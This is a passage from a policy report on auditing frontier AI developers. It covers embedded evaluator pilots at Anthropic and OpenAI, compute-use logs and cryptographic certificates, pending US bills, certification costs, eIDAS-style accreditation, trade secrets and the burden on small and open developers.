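Auditors can also follow up on something nobody thought to certify. They can read internal messages, ask an engineer why a test was dropped and judge whether the answer makes sense. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows the value of that judgement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They disagreed about how to interpret evidence, and no proof system can resolve that kind of disagreement.

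Anthropic and OpenAI now give some auditors internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put at six people. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, announcing assessments by four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine training, testing and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Another group has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

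These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. NPR reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion about access. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but a long one could make a finding about a fast-changing model useless. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

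Auditors also usually rely on the company's own records. If those records list a training run at 6 × 10²⁵ operations, an auditor can look for inconsistencies but may have no independent measurement to compare with that figure. The public then has to trust both the auditor's skill and the company's records.

### How auditors could use certificates

An audit of computation needs both inside auditors and certificates, because the auditors are better at deciding what a company should measure and certificates are better at preventing the company from changing the measurements afterwards.

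Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would give the chip-hours used and details such as the model and type of work. The company would then publish the shares of computation used for different activities. In their illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66% of computation without an agreement to slow down and 20% with one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how companies divide their computation and having embedded evaluators monitor the figures.

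A certificate could support the chip-hours in such a database, but someone still has to decide whether an experiment counts as capability research or safety research. A combined audit might work like this:

1. The company adds each job to a log as it runs, and publishes the log's root every day.
2. Hardware reports or power records support the number of chip-hours.
3. The auditor picks jobs at random, reads the code and talks to the staff responsible.
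4. The auditor signs a conclusion that names the log's root, so everyone knows which records it covers.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computation, a company with a million chips could still hide a great deal. At the speed assumed earlier for treaty verification, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the hidden amount in a year would be:

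`1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × 6% × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations`

The method could therefore show a shift from 66% to 20%, but it could not rule out one secret training run.

Cryptographic commitments could also make redactions less damaging. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had used its redaction rights and whether the missing evidence was important to the findings. METR could go further and publish a commitment to the full evidence. A court or regulator that later obtained the documents could then confirm that they were the ones METR had seen.

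### Proposals in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and give the regulator power to block dangerous ones.

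The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent verification organisations, which might use certificates to check a company's account of its training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government limit the inputs to frontier development. If those inputs included computation, the government would need to measure it, and a certificate with an enforceable ceiling would suit that purpose. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

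Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Who would pay

Peigné and colleagues estimate that certifying a $100 million training run would add $2–10 million, or 2–10%, to its cost. A company with annual sales of €10 billion could face an EU fine of up to €300 million, so it might be willing to pay for a certificate that protected it. But the Act does not provide for lower fines or fewer inspections in return for cryptographic evidence. Most developers will find it cheaper to fill in the form than to certify their training runs until a regulator offers a benefit of this kind.

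Audits also cost money and take staff time. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (Anthropic, 2023) describes an outside safety assessment that needed full-time help from Anthropic's staff and took them away from internal testing. If auditors could use certificates to check routine facts automatically, they and the developer's staff could have more time for difficult questions.

If developers choose and pay their own issuer, the issuer has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators rule out owning shares in the company under review. Issuers need similar rules, and a regulator could go further by charging developers a fee and choosing the issuer for them.

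### Accreditation and liability

A certificate can be false because the developer lied, because someone broke the enclave, or because an auditor signed without checking. Under the AI Act, the developer faces the fine for misleading information, whoever signed the certificate. A customer who relied on the certificate might want to sue the issuer, but if the issuer is a chip maker or software company, it would probably have disclaimed responsibility in its contract.

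The EU's eIDAS regulation already deals with part of this, as it covers companies that issue electronic signatures and timestamps. A "qualified" provider must pay for an audit at least every two years. If the provider breaks the rules and causes damage, courts presume it was at fault unless it proves otherwise. In exchange, courts presume its timestamps are accurate. A 2024 amendment added electronic ledgers, which could include a transparency log.

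A developer could use such a provider today to establish when it committed to a dataset. Extending the scheme to claims about training would require technical standards for replay, enclaves and proofs, and inspectors who can test them. Accreditation also does not guarantee security, since DigiNotar was a supervised issuer of legally recognised signatures when an intruder broke in.

### Trade secrets and self-incrimination

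Anthropic gives evaluators access partly because it considers information about computation and training too commercially sensitive to publish. A certificate can keep an exact figure private by proving only that it falls within a range. The Commission could receive more detail than the public because it has a legal duty of confidentiality.

Even with zero-knowledge proofs, developers have a more basic conflict of interest, because a dataset commitment that lets a newspaper prove its articles were used is evidence against the developer. Developers will readily certify that they left out a benchmark's questions, but few will volunteer to certify that they trained on a collection of pirated books. Publishers will therefore need a law or a court order to get the certificates that matter most to them.

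### Small and open developers

A rule tied to 10²⁵ operations would affect few small developers. At 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour and an assumed price of $2 an hour, the computation alone would cost:

`10²⁵ / (1.44 × 10¹⁸) × $2 ≈ $14 million`

Training a university model with 10²² operations would cost about $14,000, and an audited certificate for it could easily cost more. This would become a problem if hubs or large customers demanded the same certificate for every model. A hobbyist can sign a file for free, but cannot get a hardware certificate from a consumer GPU that has no protected mode.

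The AI Act exempts developers of qualifying open models from the technical documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Developers who also publish their data, code and checkpoints can let anyone replay a training step and check that the result matches bit for bit, as with Donaghy and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model. This is better evidence than an issuer's signature. A regulator that accepted public replay instead of a paid certificate would spare these developers most of the cost of certification, although publishing the data also makes it easier for copyright owners to sue them.
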